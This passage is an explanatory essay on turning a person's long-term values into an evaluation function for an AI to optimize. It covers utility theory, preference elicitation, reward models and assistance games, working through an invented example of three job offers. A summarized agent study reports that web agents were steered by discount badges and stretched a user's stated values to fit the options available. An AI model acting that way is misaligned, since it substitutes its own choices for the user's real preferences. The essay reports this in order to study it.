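# Choosing for someone: how to specify what an AI should optimize when the goal is a person's long-term values

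## What a choice needs before it can be delegated

An evaluation function is a rule that rates how good an option is, so that a person or a machine can compare options and search among them. A chess program has such a rule, but people who ask an AI system for the best job, medical treatment or savings plan usually have none to give it. They have long-term values, meaning what they care about over years rather than what pleases them when they choose, and they hope the system will find the option that serves those values best. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have all worked on how to turn such values into a rule, but they disagree about the method, and some doubt that a complete rule exists.

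### Closed and open-ended tasks

A closed task comes with a clear test of success. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the notes to a 2019 talk by the research organisation's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, gives a few examples, including winning at Go (measured by territory on the board), raising a company's revenue (measured by the revenue figure), and getting Bob to buy a book (measured by whether he paid). In an open-ended task, such as designing a great board game or finding a book that will help Bob, working out what counts as success is part of the work. Before any book can count as a good answer, somebody has to work out what Bob most needs help with and which ways of helping he would prefer.

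The two tasks about Bob look alike, and it is easy to substitute a closed task for an open one. Ought gives the example of Facebook's news feed, which its builders could tune for time spent on the page but not for what is most valuable to the reader. Time spent is a proxy, a measurable standard used in place of the one people really mean.

Stuhlmüller's main case is someone wondering whether to have laser eye surgery or go on wearing glasses. Plenty of experts know more about it than the patient does. Suppose, though, that all they care about is the score the patient gives their answer, which could be money for a human expert or, for a machine, the reward signal that training pushes it to increase. That is unfair to most doctors, and Stuhlmüller granted that one will probably have to assume more about the experts in the end. It is a reasonable starting point for a system whose training consisted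 of chasing a score. The patient now has two problems. The outcome takes years to arrive and is hard to read when it does, and the experts' reasoning rests on knowledge that the patient lacks, which was the point of asking them. (Ought's own proposal, factored evaluation, breaks the big question into smaller ones that the patient can judge.)

### A test for proposed solutions

The idea that a problem needs a test is older than the name "artificial intelligence". In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, drafted in 1952, John McCarthy (1956) called a problem well-defined if there is a test that confirms any correct solution in a finite number of steps. The test may run forever on a wrong one. A machine can use such a test to find a solution without knowing anything about the subject. It goes through the candidates in order, testing each for a few steps and returning to the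 unfinished ones for a few more, so that a test that never ends doesn't block the search. The machine eventually finds a solution if one exists, but otherwise it may keep searching forever.

This is hopeless as a practical method. McCarthy compared it to looking for a proof by checking every possible English essay, and in *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982) he recalled that the idea had not seemed promising even at the time. The definition lasted better than the method. It appears again in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the 1955 document that gave the field its name, and in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), where Marvin Minsky remarked that in one sense all well-defined problems are trivial, since blind search will solve them eventually. For chess, that search would cover some 10^120 move choices.

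A test lets someone delegate without having to trust the solver, which matters more to them than the inefficiency. The solver can be ignorant or self-interested, or can guess at random. A sudoku with two sevens in a row is wrong no matter who filled it in. Without a test, nothing guides the search, and a more powerful solver produces more candidates with no way to choose between them.

Sometimes a weaker tool is enough, such as the comparator Minsky imagined, a device that picks the better of any two attempts. A comparator doesn't set a goal by itself, but if its choices are transitive (when X beats Y and Y beats Z, X beats Z), then "progress" has a meaning, and one can tell a machine to do the best it can in the time available. Much current AI training relies on something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's answers, and the training process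 uses those noisy comparisons to estimate a hidden standard of quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, contrasts it with training on verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker scores mathematics or code. The checker works only where someone can verify the output objectively, and even there it usually captures a narrow notion of quality. Human feedback is still necessary for subjective tasks.

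In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei makes a stronger claim, "verifier's law", which says that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how easily its answers can be checked. His conditions are that everyone agrees what a good solution is, that a check takes seconds, that many checks can run at once, that the result closely tracks quality, and that solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons meets all of these conditions. A new diet fails them because, although anyone can propose one in a sentence, it takes years to find out whether it does any good. A choice of career is even harder to check, because nobody can try it out on a thousand copies of the same person. Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and AI has solved them. He also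 observes that hard-to-verify benchmarks would be unlikely to become popular, so this record includes few tasks of the kind at issue here.

Partial tests are much easier to find. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds a training method on checks that can show an answer is wrong but can't show it is right. For example, a program that fails its unit tests is wrong, but one that passes may still have faults the tests don't cover. Personal choices have plenty of checks like this. A salary that doesn't cover the rent rules a job out, but one that does isn't enough to show that the person should take the job.

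McCarthy ended his 1956 paper by conceding that not every worthwhile problem is well-defined in his sense. His example was a problem that has more or less satisfactory answers but no way to tell, in reasonable time, whether a given answer can be improved. Most large personal decisions are like this.

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973) examined these leftover cases in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. He listed six marks of a well-structured problem, beginning with a definite criterion for testing solutions and a mechanical way to apply it. The others require the solver to be able to represent the possible states, the moves between them, everything it might learn and the behaviour of the outside world, all with a practicable amount of computation. An architect designing a house starts with almost none of this. The client mentions a family size and a budget, and the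 remaining criteria emerge during the design. Thinking about heating, for example, raises the question of a target temperature, then of fuels and insulation. Each sub-problem is fairly well structured while the architect is working on it, but the design problem as a whole never is.

Simon concluded that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that problems become well structured only while someone is preparing them for a solver. Even chess is well structured only in principle, because "best move" has an exact meaning but a program has to maximize an approximate evaluation function instead. He was optimistic that machines would need no new kind of process to work on ill-structured problems. He may well be right that they could produce a finished house this way, but it doesn't follow that the house is the best one for the client, because the architect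 supplied much of the standard during the work. Simon noted that an architect who designs the façade before the floor plan will arrive at a different kind of house. Similarly, an adviser who starts with salary could reach a different recommendation from one who starts with where the client's parents live.

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called problems of social policy "wicked" because nobody can describe them definitively and a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good to measure a policy against. A single person's choice avoids part of this, since there is only one person to satisfy, but the difficulty of describing the problem remains.

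### Ana's three offers

In an invented example, Ana has three job offers and has scored each one from 0 to 1 on the four things she says she cares about.

| | Pay | Free time | Closeness to family | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Offer B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Offer C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

"Which offer pays most?" is a closed question, and the answer is A. Ana wants to know which offer is best for her in the long run. No offer scores highest on every criterion, so the scores alone don't determine the answer. The simplest evaluation function multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, and which offer comes out on top depends heavily on the weights.

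| Weights | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on each | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | B |
| Pay 0.30, free time 0.20, family 0.25, meaning 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 | A |
| Meaning 0.40, the others 0.20 each | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | C |

### Existence, uniqueness, stability

The mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the notion of a well-posed problem in 1902. A problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the problem's conditions. Similarly, a choice problem is well-posed if a best option exists, is unique except for ties, and stays the same when the question is asked in a trivially different way. "Choose what is best for me in the long run" can fail each of these conditions.

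With three offers and a consistent ranking, a best one must exist. But Ana's ranking may not be consistent. If she prefers A to B when she thinks about money, B to C when she thinks about her family, and C to A when she thinks about meaning, no offer is best. There may also be no best option because her question, as she put it, is about how to live, which means comparing plans and not just three offers. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that outside toy problems there is usually no best plan. His example is an office robot that must take a document to one of two offices. Delivering to office 1 beats delivering to office 2. But delivering to office 2 and then recharging the battery beats only delivering to office 1, and loses to delivering to office 1 and then recharging. Since a planner can nearly always add another worthwhile errand, nearly every plan has a better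 rival.

One could stop the regress by ranking only "universal plans", which cover everything an agent will do for the rest of its existence and so leave nothing to add. Pollock replies that an agent that notices just 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to plan for 2^300 situations, about 10^90, which is more than the estimated number of particles in the universe. Ana's life is finite, so there may be a best plan for it, but neither she nor any machine will find it by comparing all of them. Pollock would instead have the agent ask whether a new plan improves the total of what it already intends to do. This resembles Minsky's comparator, which can distinguish better from worse without a definition of best.

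The table of weights puts uniqueness in doubt because several sets of weights seem reasonable to Ana but produce different winners. Her question is therefore really several questions with the same wording. A tie would be harmless, since A and B would be equally good and she could toss a coin.

Stability can fail because of how a form is laid out. Suppose an adviser splits "pay" into "salary" and "pension", gives each offer its old pay score on both lines, and weights all five lines equally. The jobs haven't changed, but A now scores 0.64, C 0.52 and B 0.48, so B has dropped from first place to last. When a finite list has a clear leader, a small enough change in the weights won't change the winner. But in Ana's case, shifting 0.05 of weight from free time to pay puts A ahead of B, and few people know their own priorities that precisely.

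*Generic Well-Posedness in Some Classes of Optimization Problems* (Revalski, 1987) shows that the majority of problems in a broad class of minimization problems are well-posed, in a technical sense of "majority" from topology. This result doesn't cover Ana's choice, because each problem in that class has a set of options and a function to minimize, and she lacks both.

### Six things to settle

Writing an evaluation function for Ana means answering six questions, whether or not anyone notices answering them.

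The function could rank acts (accept offer A), outcomes (Ana's situation in ten years) or whole lives, and this choice affects what it recommends. Pollock shows this with the example of a one-ton truck and two loads, a ton of gold and a ton of silver. A function that scores one trip at a time may rank taking both loads at once highest, despite the risk to the springs. It will never recommend making two trips, even though that is better. Likewise, five years at A to pay off debts, followed by a job like C, may suit Ana better than any of the three offers taken alone.

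Before a choice can be delegated, someone also has to decide whose judgement counts, and at what date. Ana may weigh pay and family differently at sixty than at thirty, and the job she takes could change how she weighs them.

Her scores are also guesses, so the function has to specify what information it uses. It might use what she knows today, what a diligent adviser could find out, or all the facts, including how the job would turn out. An offer can look best on today's information and worst given all the facts, which nobody has when the choice is made.

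Weights alone don't fully describe how goods trade off. Adding up weighted scores assumes that an extra hour of free time is worth the same whether or not Ana's family lives nearby, and that enough of one good can make up for having none of another. If Ana requires closeness to family, C is ruled out whatever its other scores.

Risk and time need their own weights. Suppose there is an even chance that a reorganisation removes the meaningful part of the job. Under the weights that put C first, C's expected score then falls from 0.60 to 0.40, below both rivals, and someone who particularly dreads that outcome would score C lower still. A request for what is best "in the long run" also leaves the discount rate unspecified. A benefit thirty years away counts for about 23 per cent of its value if the future is discounted at 5 per cent a year, but about 74 per cent at 1 per cent.

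Finally, the function needs a policy for pairs of options that have no clear ranking. Ana might consider B and C for a week and find neither better, yet not feel that they are equal. The function could return a tie, return no answer, or send the question back to her. Some philosophers think such options stand in a distinct relation, which they call parity.

### Preference and utility

Economists and decision theorists have a standard way of packing these answers into numbers. A preference is a ranking of one option against another: Ana prefers B to A, or the reverse, or is indifferent. A utility function is an evaluation function over outcomes that represents a complete and consistent set of preferences by numbers, with the higher number going to the preferred outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the objects of choice become lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with their probabilities.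 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when numbers can represent preferences between lotteries. In the usual textbook form there are four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, there is some probability at which a gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y for certain.
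- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of some third thing does not change which of them the person prefers.

If Ana's preferences meet all four, there is a function $u$ such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility, $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$, is higher. Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$. Her preferences determine $u$ except for the choice of zero and unit, which also differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

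Ana could check some consequences of the conditions. With equal weights, B scores 0.60, A 0.55 and C 0.50. If those scores are her utilities, she must be indifferent between having A for certain and a coin toss between B and C, since the toss is also worth 0.55. She may well find that absurd and want A for certain. In that case the weighted sum might still rank the three offers correctly, but it is not her utility function, and a system that used it to choose among risky plans would choose wrongly for her.

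The theorem lets a person with complete, consistent preferences represent them as numbers, but it can't supply a preference between B and C to someone who has none. So it matters what Ana brings to the choice, and there are four main views on this. The first is that she already has a ranking of the offers, which can be measured through well-chosen questions or observations of her behaviour. The second is that the right standard is what she would conclude after ideal reflection, even if she could not state it now. The third is that people should judge the recommendation and the reasoning behind it, instead of trying to score how her life turns out. The fourth is that no complete standard exists before Ana chooses, because she settles part of what matters to her by choosing.

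## First view: the person's ranking already exists and can be measured

In the first view, Ana's values are a quantity to estimate, like blood pressure. She already cares about some things more than others, and her answers to questions are imperfect measurements of how much more. If she hesitates between offers B and C, her preference may be hard to measure or the two offers may be close, but her hesitation doesn't show that she has no ranking.

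One argument for this view is that people's choices have patterns their friends can predict, and something must account for those patterns. Another is that anyone who recommends a job to Ana relies on some estimate of what she cares about, and refusing to measure leaves that estimate unexamined. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney (1975) made a practical version of this point in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*. An organisation may spend several man-years modelling the effects of a policy, and then the person in charge weighs them all in their head in about a week. Keeney thought some of the effort should go into the weighing.

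A measured ranking can also be checked against choices. In a 1965 study that Keeney describes, Yntema and Klem asked twenty experienced US Air Force pilots how safe it is to land with a given cloud ceiling, visibility and amount of fuel. They built an evaluation function for each pilot, gave him forty pairs of situations to choose between, and compared his choices with the ones his function implied. They judged the results satisfactory, though Keeney doesn't give the rate of agreement. The pilots had far more practice at landing planes than Ana will ever get at choosing careers, but the method doesn't seem to need specialists. Keeney assessed the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to weigh running short against letting blood go out of date. She had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training, and the interview went smoothly.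 He came to suspect that willingness to think hard about the consequences matters more than a quantitative education.

### Asking about trade-offs and gambles

Multi-attribute utility theory, on which Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote the standard textbook, breaks Ana's overall judgement of an offer into questions about one or two goods at a time. If she rated each offer out of ten instead, she would have to start again whenever a new offer arrived, and the rating wouldn't show her reasons. Each good becomes an attribute, a scale that records how far an option meets one objective. Her answers combine into a single function only if the goods don't interact too much, a limit the theory defines exactly with two conditions.

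- Preferential independence: a pair of attributes has this property if the person's trade-offs between the two stay the same whatever the level of the others. Suppose Ana would give up €300 a month for an extra free day when she lives near her parents. The condition requires her to accept the same exchange when she lives far away.
- Utility independence: an attribute has this property if the person's choices among gambles on that attribute alone stay the same whatever the level of the others. If Ana would gamble with her pay in a job she found meaningful but not in a dull one, pay fails the test.

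Keeney's main theorem covers three or more attributes. Suppose that one attribute is utility independent of all the others, and that every pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. The person's utility function then has one of two forms. Write $u_i(x_i)$ for the utility of attribute $i$ taken alone, running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and $k_i$ for a constant between 0 and 1. The additive form is the weighted sum

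$$u(x) = \sum_i k_i\,u_i(x_i)$$

and the multiplicative form is

$$1 + k\,u(x) = \prod_i \bigl(1 + k\,k_i\,u_i(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $k$ is a non-zero number above −1 that solves $1 + k = \prod_i (1 + k\,k_i)$.

If the constants $k_i$ add up to 1, the function is additive. If they add up to less, $k$ is positive and the goods reinforce one another. If they add up to more, $k$ is negative and having one good partly makes up for lacking another. With two goods, $x$ and $y$, the theorem requires each to be utility independent of the other. Constants of 0.4 each give $k = 1.25$ and the function $0.4x + 0.4y + 0.2xy$. A job halfway up both scales then scores 0.45, while a job at the top of one scale and the bottom of the other scores 0.40. With constants of 0.6 each, the last term becomes $-0.2xy$, and the second job scores higher, at 0.60 to 0.55.

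An interviewer could find Ana's numbers in four steps.

1. Set the ends of each scale, meaning the worst and best pay, free time and so on that she might realistically get.
2. Find the curve for each good. Ana imagines a coin toss between the lowest and the highest pay and names the certain pay she would find just as good. That level gets 0.5, and similar questions about each half fill in the rest.
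3. Compare the goods. Ana imagines a job at the bottom of every scale and picks the one good she would most like to raise to the top. She picks meaning. The interviewer then asks how high a meaning score would be worth as much to her as raising pay from bottom to top. She answers 0.83 for pay, 0.83 for free time and 0.67 for closeness to family.
4. Ask about one gamble. Ana compares a job that is certain to have meaning at the top and everything else at the bottom with a gamble that puts everything at the top with probability $p$ and everything at the bottom otherwise. The value of $p$ at which she can't choose between them is the constant for meaning.

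Suppose $p$ is 0.30. Given the answers from the third step, the constants for pay and free time are then 0.25 each (0.83 × 0.30), and the constant for family is 0.20. The four constants add up to 1, so the additive form applies and they are ordinary weights. The first row of the table shows the result.

| Weights (pay, free time, family, meaning) | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.55 | B |
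| 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | C |

Offer B wins, but moving less than 0.02 of weight from free time to meaning is enough to tie it with C, and moving 0.05 puts C first. C would have won if Ana had changed a single answer, matching free time with a meaning score of 0.70 instead of 0.83 (with the weights rescaled to add up to 1). The form of the function matters less here. If she had put $p$ at 0.24, the constants would have added up to 0.8, $k$ would have been about 0.76, and the multiplicative form would have given A 0.45, B 0.51 and C 0.49, leaving the order unchanged.

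A weight means nothing until the ends of its scale are set. Ana may call money vital, but if all three offers paid within €500 a year of one another, pay should hardly affect the result. Companies also overlook these ranges. In 1972 a planning committee at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an American engineering firm, gave weights to twelve goals, such as 0.12 for retained earnings and 0.15 for the scope of the firm's services. The first fault Keeney (1975) listed in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* was that the committee had set the weights without explicitly considering how far each measure could vary.

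The independence conditions can also fail in practice. Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the firm's affiliates, considered splitting the goal of higher base pay into separate goals for three ranks of staff. They found that the amount of retained earnings worth giving up for the most junior group depended on what the senior groups received. If the seniors got large rises, it seemed reasonable to spend more on bringing the juniors up to a comparable level. A weighted sum of separate scales cannot represent this concern about fairness between groups. The committee also dropped one of the twelve goals because others already covered it, which avoided the kind of double counting that arose when Ana's adviser split pay into salary and pension.

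The textbook's main worked case is a much bigger decision than a choice of job. In the summer of 1971, Keeney, Raiffa and Richard de Neufville spent 50 man-days advising Mexico's Ministry of Public Works on where the capital's air traffic should go (Keeney and Raiffa 1993, *Airport Development for Mexico City*). Their first model compared ways of dividing domestic, international and military flights among airports, and rated each on cost, capacity, safety, access time, noise and social disruption. The utility function represented the preferences of one man, the Director of Airports. He set how much noise counted, and the people living under the flight path might have weighted it differently. A second model added political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course. Keeney reported that the work had a major impact on the ministry's recommendations to the President, but that its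 effect on the final decision was unclear.

Ana at least has no doubt about whose utility function to use. Richard Meyer of Harvard Business School applied the theory to a problem more like hers, deciding how much to spend between thirty and forty and how much to keep for retirement. His attributes were the person's consumption in each year until death, with the date of death unknown. The method can therefore cover long horizons, but the person has to answer questions at thirty about what they will want at sixty.

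### Inferring values from choices

Interviews take effort, and people sometimes describe themselves as they would like to be. The alternative is to infer their ranking from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function, which scores situations, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning takes observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000.

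Suppose that last year Ana turned down a promotion that would have raised her pay score by 0.4 and cut her free-time score by 0.3, without changing her other scores. If she chose correctly by her own standards, 0.4 times her weight on pay must be less than 0.3 times her weight on free time, so her weight on free time must be more than a third higher. But in the interview she weighted the two equally, which would make the promotion worth taking. The program has to attribute this mismatch to some cause. Ana may have answered carelessly, misjudged the promotion, or cared about something missing from the list, such as not having to manage people.

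Many versions of the method allow for mistakes by assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In a common formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and at high values the person almost never errs. The program then searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Later work proved that what someone values can't be separated from how well they pursue it using behaviour alone, so the program's estimate depends on the assumption about errors.

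With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. If options X and Y have scores $r_X$ and $r_Y$, the probability that the person picks X is

$$P(X \text{ over } Y) = \frac{e^{r_X}}{e^{r_X} + e^{r_Y}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_X - r_Y)}}.$$

Only the difference between two offers' scores affects the model's prediction. Suppose Ana compares the offers on many different days. She picks B over C three times in four (odds of 3 to 1) and A over C three times in five (odds of 1.5 to 1). The model then predicts that she will pick B over A at odds of 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent of the time. If she instead picks A over B on most days, no single scale fits her choices, which makes the first view easier to refute than people sometimes suppose.

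Developers use the same formula to train reward models, which are neural networks that score an AI system's outputs. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices between pairs of answers as probable as possible, by maximizing the sum of $\log P(\text{chosen over rejected})$ over all the pairs. Most reinforcement learning from human feedback estimates the hidden standard of quality this way.

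A Bradley–Terry score is flawed as a measure of value because it reflects how reliably people pick an option, not how much better they find it. If Ana had to choose between offer B and a copy that paid one euro more a year, she would presumably pick the copy every time, and the best-fitting scores would then be infinitely far apart. Pooling different people's choices adds another problem, because a 60–40 split could come from people who all waver or from two groups who never waver but disagree, and the fitted score would be the same. A model of what people generally prefer may be a useful starting guess about Ana, but she wants an answer based on her own preferences.

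### Assistance games and the price of a question

An estimate of someone's values comes with uncertainty, and a system that keeps track of that uncertainty can act on it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues built this idea into a formal model in 2016. In an assistance game, as people now call it, a person and an AI system both receive the same payoff, which is the person's utility. The person knows her utility function, but the AI system starts with only a probability for each function she might have. It earns more when it finds out which one is right, so it has a reason to watch what she does, to ask, and sometimes to leave the decision to her. (A related method, inverse reward design, treats even a written objective as mere evidence of the real one.)

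Suppose the system could accept an offer on Ana's behalf, and it estimates a 60 per cent chance that accepting is worth 0.3 more to her than declining and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth 0.4 less. Accepting has an expected value of 0.02. If Ana can tell which case she is in, letting her decide is worth 0.18, because she will decline the bad offer. If she misjudges either case with probability $e$, the value is $0.18 - 0.34e$, so deferring is still better until she errs about 47 per cent of the time. A system that was already certain of her utility would gain nothing by deferring. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on the system not being overconfident, and the game doesn't ensure that.

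By the same logic, a question is worth the expected value of the best choice after hearing the answer, minus that of the best choice without it. Ronald Howard set out this way of valuing information in 1966. Suppose a system assigns equal probability to the two sets of weights in the table above being Ana's.

- Without asking, it would expect 0.515 from A, 0.555 from B and 0.565 from C, so it would recommend C.
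- If it asked and got a reliable answer, it would recommend B or C as appropriate, for an average of 0.575. The question is worth 0.010.
- If her answer were right only 80 per cent of the time, the average would be 0.569, and the question would be worth 0.004.

A question is worth nothing if every possible answer leads to the same recommendation, however interesting the answer might be.

A defender of measurement can also use these numbers to respond to Ana's unstable result. Her winner changes with a small shift in the weights because B and C are nearly level, so she loses little from a wrong choice between them, on average 0.03 or less if the system simply picks one. She should worry about large errors, such as leaving out a good altogether. Still, she might well spend ten minutes on a question to gain 0.010, which isn't trivial on a scale where 1 is the distance between the worst and the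 best job she could expect in every respect.

### Language models as interviewers

The methods so far need someone to list the goods in advance. If Ana wants to live nearby because her father is ill, a form with four scales will miss the reason. A language model can ask her why and follow up on her answer. Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas proposed this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), the model asks a user open-ended questions and infers how they want a task done. The researchers compared it with prompts that users write unaided and with active learning, in which a system chooses examples for the user to label. They tested how well a language model could predict the user's decisions from what each method had gathered. They reported that the interviews covered nuances that users'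 own prompts left out.

An interviewer that can ask anything has to decide when to stop. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study this for web agents, which are AI systems that book, buy and schedule things for a user and may work for the same person for years. They start from the idea that a question can be worth asking over time even if it isn't worth asking for today's task alone. Suppose asking for someone's seat preference carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing it improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking will never ask, because it would lose 0.10 each time. Over four bookings, though, the answer adds 0.20, for a net gain of 0.05. In general, the agent should ask if it expects to use the answer more times than the penalty divided by the gain per use, which here means more than three.

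To test this, the researchers generated artificial users, each with 27 attributes such as seating, diet or budget, about half of them hidden from the agent at first. The tasks came from 16 families, including flights, restaurants, gifts and meetings. The researchers could compute exactly how good every choice was for a given user, and penalized the agent for each question and each sensitive disclosure. The table gives averages for 180 users over ten tasks, each with a maximum score of 1.

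| How the agent decides what to ask | Questions | Utility before costs | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Asks everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Asks what a language model thinks most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
| Values each answer for the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Values each answer across future tasks | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Knows the answers and future tasks already | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

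When the language model itself judged which questions were important, it did worse than an agent that asked nothing. It asked about every decoy the researchers had planted, attributes such as a favourite colour that look personal but never affect a task. The method that counts future uses beat the one that counts only the current task by just 0.09, and the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.06).

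The advantage is clearer where the theory predicts it. Over 20 tasks, about a third of the preferences that were feasible and worthwhile to learn could be justified only by repeated use. The current-task method learned 5 per cent of these, and the long-term method learned 80 per cent. Among the 120 users who had such preferences, the long-term method had a significant lead of 0.26. But it asked too many questions, since the agent with perfect knowledge learned only 45 per cent of these preferences. Predicting which tasks a particular user would bring next worked no better than treating all the task families as equally likely.

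The researchers chose the penalty for asking a question, so these figures don't show how much questioning people should tolerate.

If Wang and colleagues had set the penalty for asking questions at three tenths of the value they chose, asking everything would have scored better than asking nothing. They acknowledge that real users may answer vaguely, change their minds or find questions annoying in ways the penalty only approximates. The more important limit for Ana is that every artificial user has a complete hidden profile because the researchers wrote one, so the experiment assumes the first view and can't count as evidence for it.

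### From a stated value to a choice

If a question is worth asking because its answer can be used repeatedly, Ana's general values seem more worth asking about than her opinion of any one offer. They bear on where she lives and how she saves, as well as where she works. But a general value is useful only if the agent can use it to make a particular choice.

Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, tested this step. They built replicas of six kinds of website, including a shop, a flight search and a property site, and set 14 tasks on them, such as buying headphones or picking a restaurant. The four agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator, all of which newer systems have since overtaken. In some runs the instructions gave the user a broad value, such as tradition, frugality or universalism (concern for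 all people and for nature). Others gave a concrete preference, such as vegan food or saving money, and the rest gave neither. The researchers analysed the 427 runs that reached the final page, 220 with a value, 152 with a preference and 55 with neither.

Both kinds of instruction changed what the agents did. An agent given a preference typically applied the matching filter immediately and finished, whereas an agent given a value first had to work out what the value meant on that page. One agent whose user valued tradition decided to look for family-owned or long-established cafés and read the descriptions for signs of them. Others stated the same intention but then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. When agents saw no suitable option, they sometimes interpreted the value loosely to fit what was available, as when one reasoned that organic milk was innovative.

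Shop design also interfered with the agents' choices. Six of the tasks had badges for discounts, bestsellers and popular choices, and agents took fewer steps in those tasks. When its instructions included a value, the GPT-4o agent averaged 2.6 steps with badges and 5.9 without. Differences between the tasks could explain some of that gap, although the effect remained when the researchers controlled for the type of task. When told that the user was frugal, agents consistently chose the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less. Frugality is one of the easiest values to check, so this is a poor sign for values that are harder to check, like meaning. Runs that matched the stated value took about 1.8 more steps than runs that went against it, which may suggest that more searching helps. But the link is weak. The paper reports that it accounts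 for 13 per cent of the variation in steps, but the paper's own test statistic implies about 3 per cent.

Without guidance, the agents tended to buy cheap, highly rated products. On average, the headphones they bought were at the 9th percentile of price and the milk was at the 28th. So an agent that hasn't asked Ana what she wants will still act on some set of weights, and they may not be hers. The study gave each user only one value at a time, so it doesn't show how well an agent would handle Ana's problem, where four goods compete and the answer depends on the rates of exchange between them.

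### Which answer to record

Interviewers of every kind find that people change their answers. In 1972 the committee at Woodward-Clyde decided that the ideal level of formal training was an average of 2.25 degrees per professional, counting a bachelor's degree as one, a master's as two and a doctorate as three. Keeney writes that when someone looked at the figure again, it seemed too high, because if a quarter of the staff had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need doctorates to reach it. The analysts then drew up a table of the staff mixes that would produce each average, so that people could see what they were choosing before they answered.

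A defender of the first view can say that 2.25 was an inaccurate measurement and the later answer a better one. That seems right, since the committee had probably never wanted a firm where half the professionals held doctorates. But it changes what the interviewer is trying to measure. If Ana's second thoughts count for more than her first, the ranking that matters is the one she would give after working out what her answers imply, and she may still have much of that to do when the interview ends.

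## Second view: the standard is what the person would conclude after ideal reflection

If people's second thoughts are a better guide than their first, further reflection may improve the guide still more. On the second view, the best offer for Ana is the one she would judge best after learning every relevant fact and thinking for as long as she needed. An interviewer can't learn that judgement by asking her, because Ana hasn't done the thinking yet.

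Philosophers held versions of this view long before anyone applied it to machines. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 trace it to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the standard is what a fully informed version of the person would want their actual self to want. The extra step matters because the two selves have different needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, but a fully informed version of that person already knows them and wouldn't want to look them up.

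### Fred and the diamond

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, used an example to explain why present wishes may be the wrong standard. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he thinks it is in box A and asks for box A. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky called the request Fred's "decision" and used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along.

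Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box and will wish he had chosen the other one. He would also have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Either is a way to describe what went wrong. A test based on regret and a test based on informed choice give the same result for Fred, but they may give different results for Ana. Suppose offer A would gradually turn her into someone who cares mostly about money and is glad she took the job. She would never regret taking it, but she might refuse it today if she could foresee that change. If so, offer A passes the regret test and fails the informed-choice test. The second view relies mainly on informed choice.

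Yudkowsky uses "extrapolation" to mean working out a person's volition from what one knows about them. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, lists three directions for extrapolating one person's volition.

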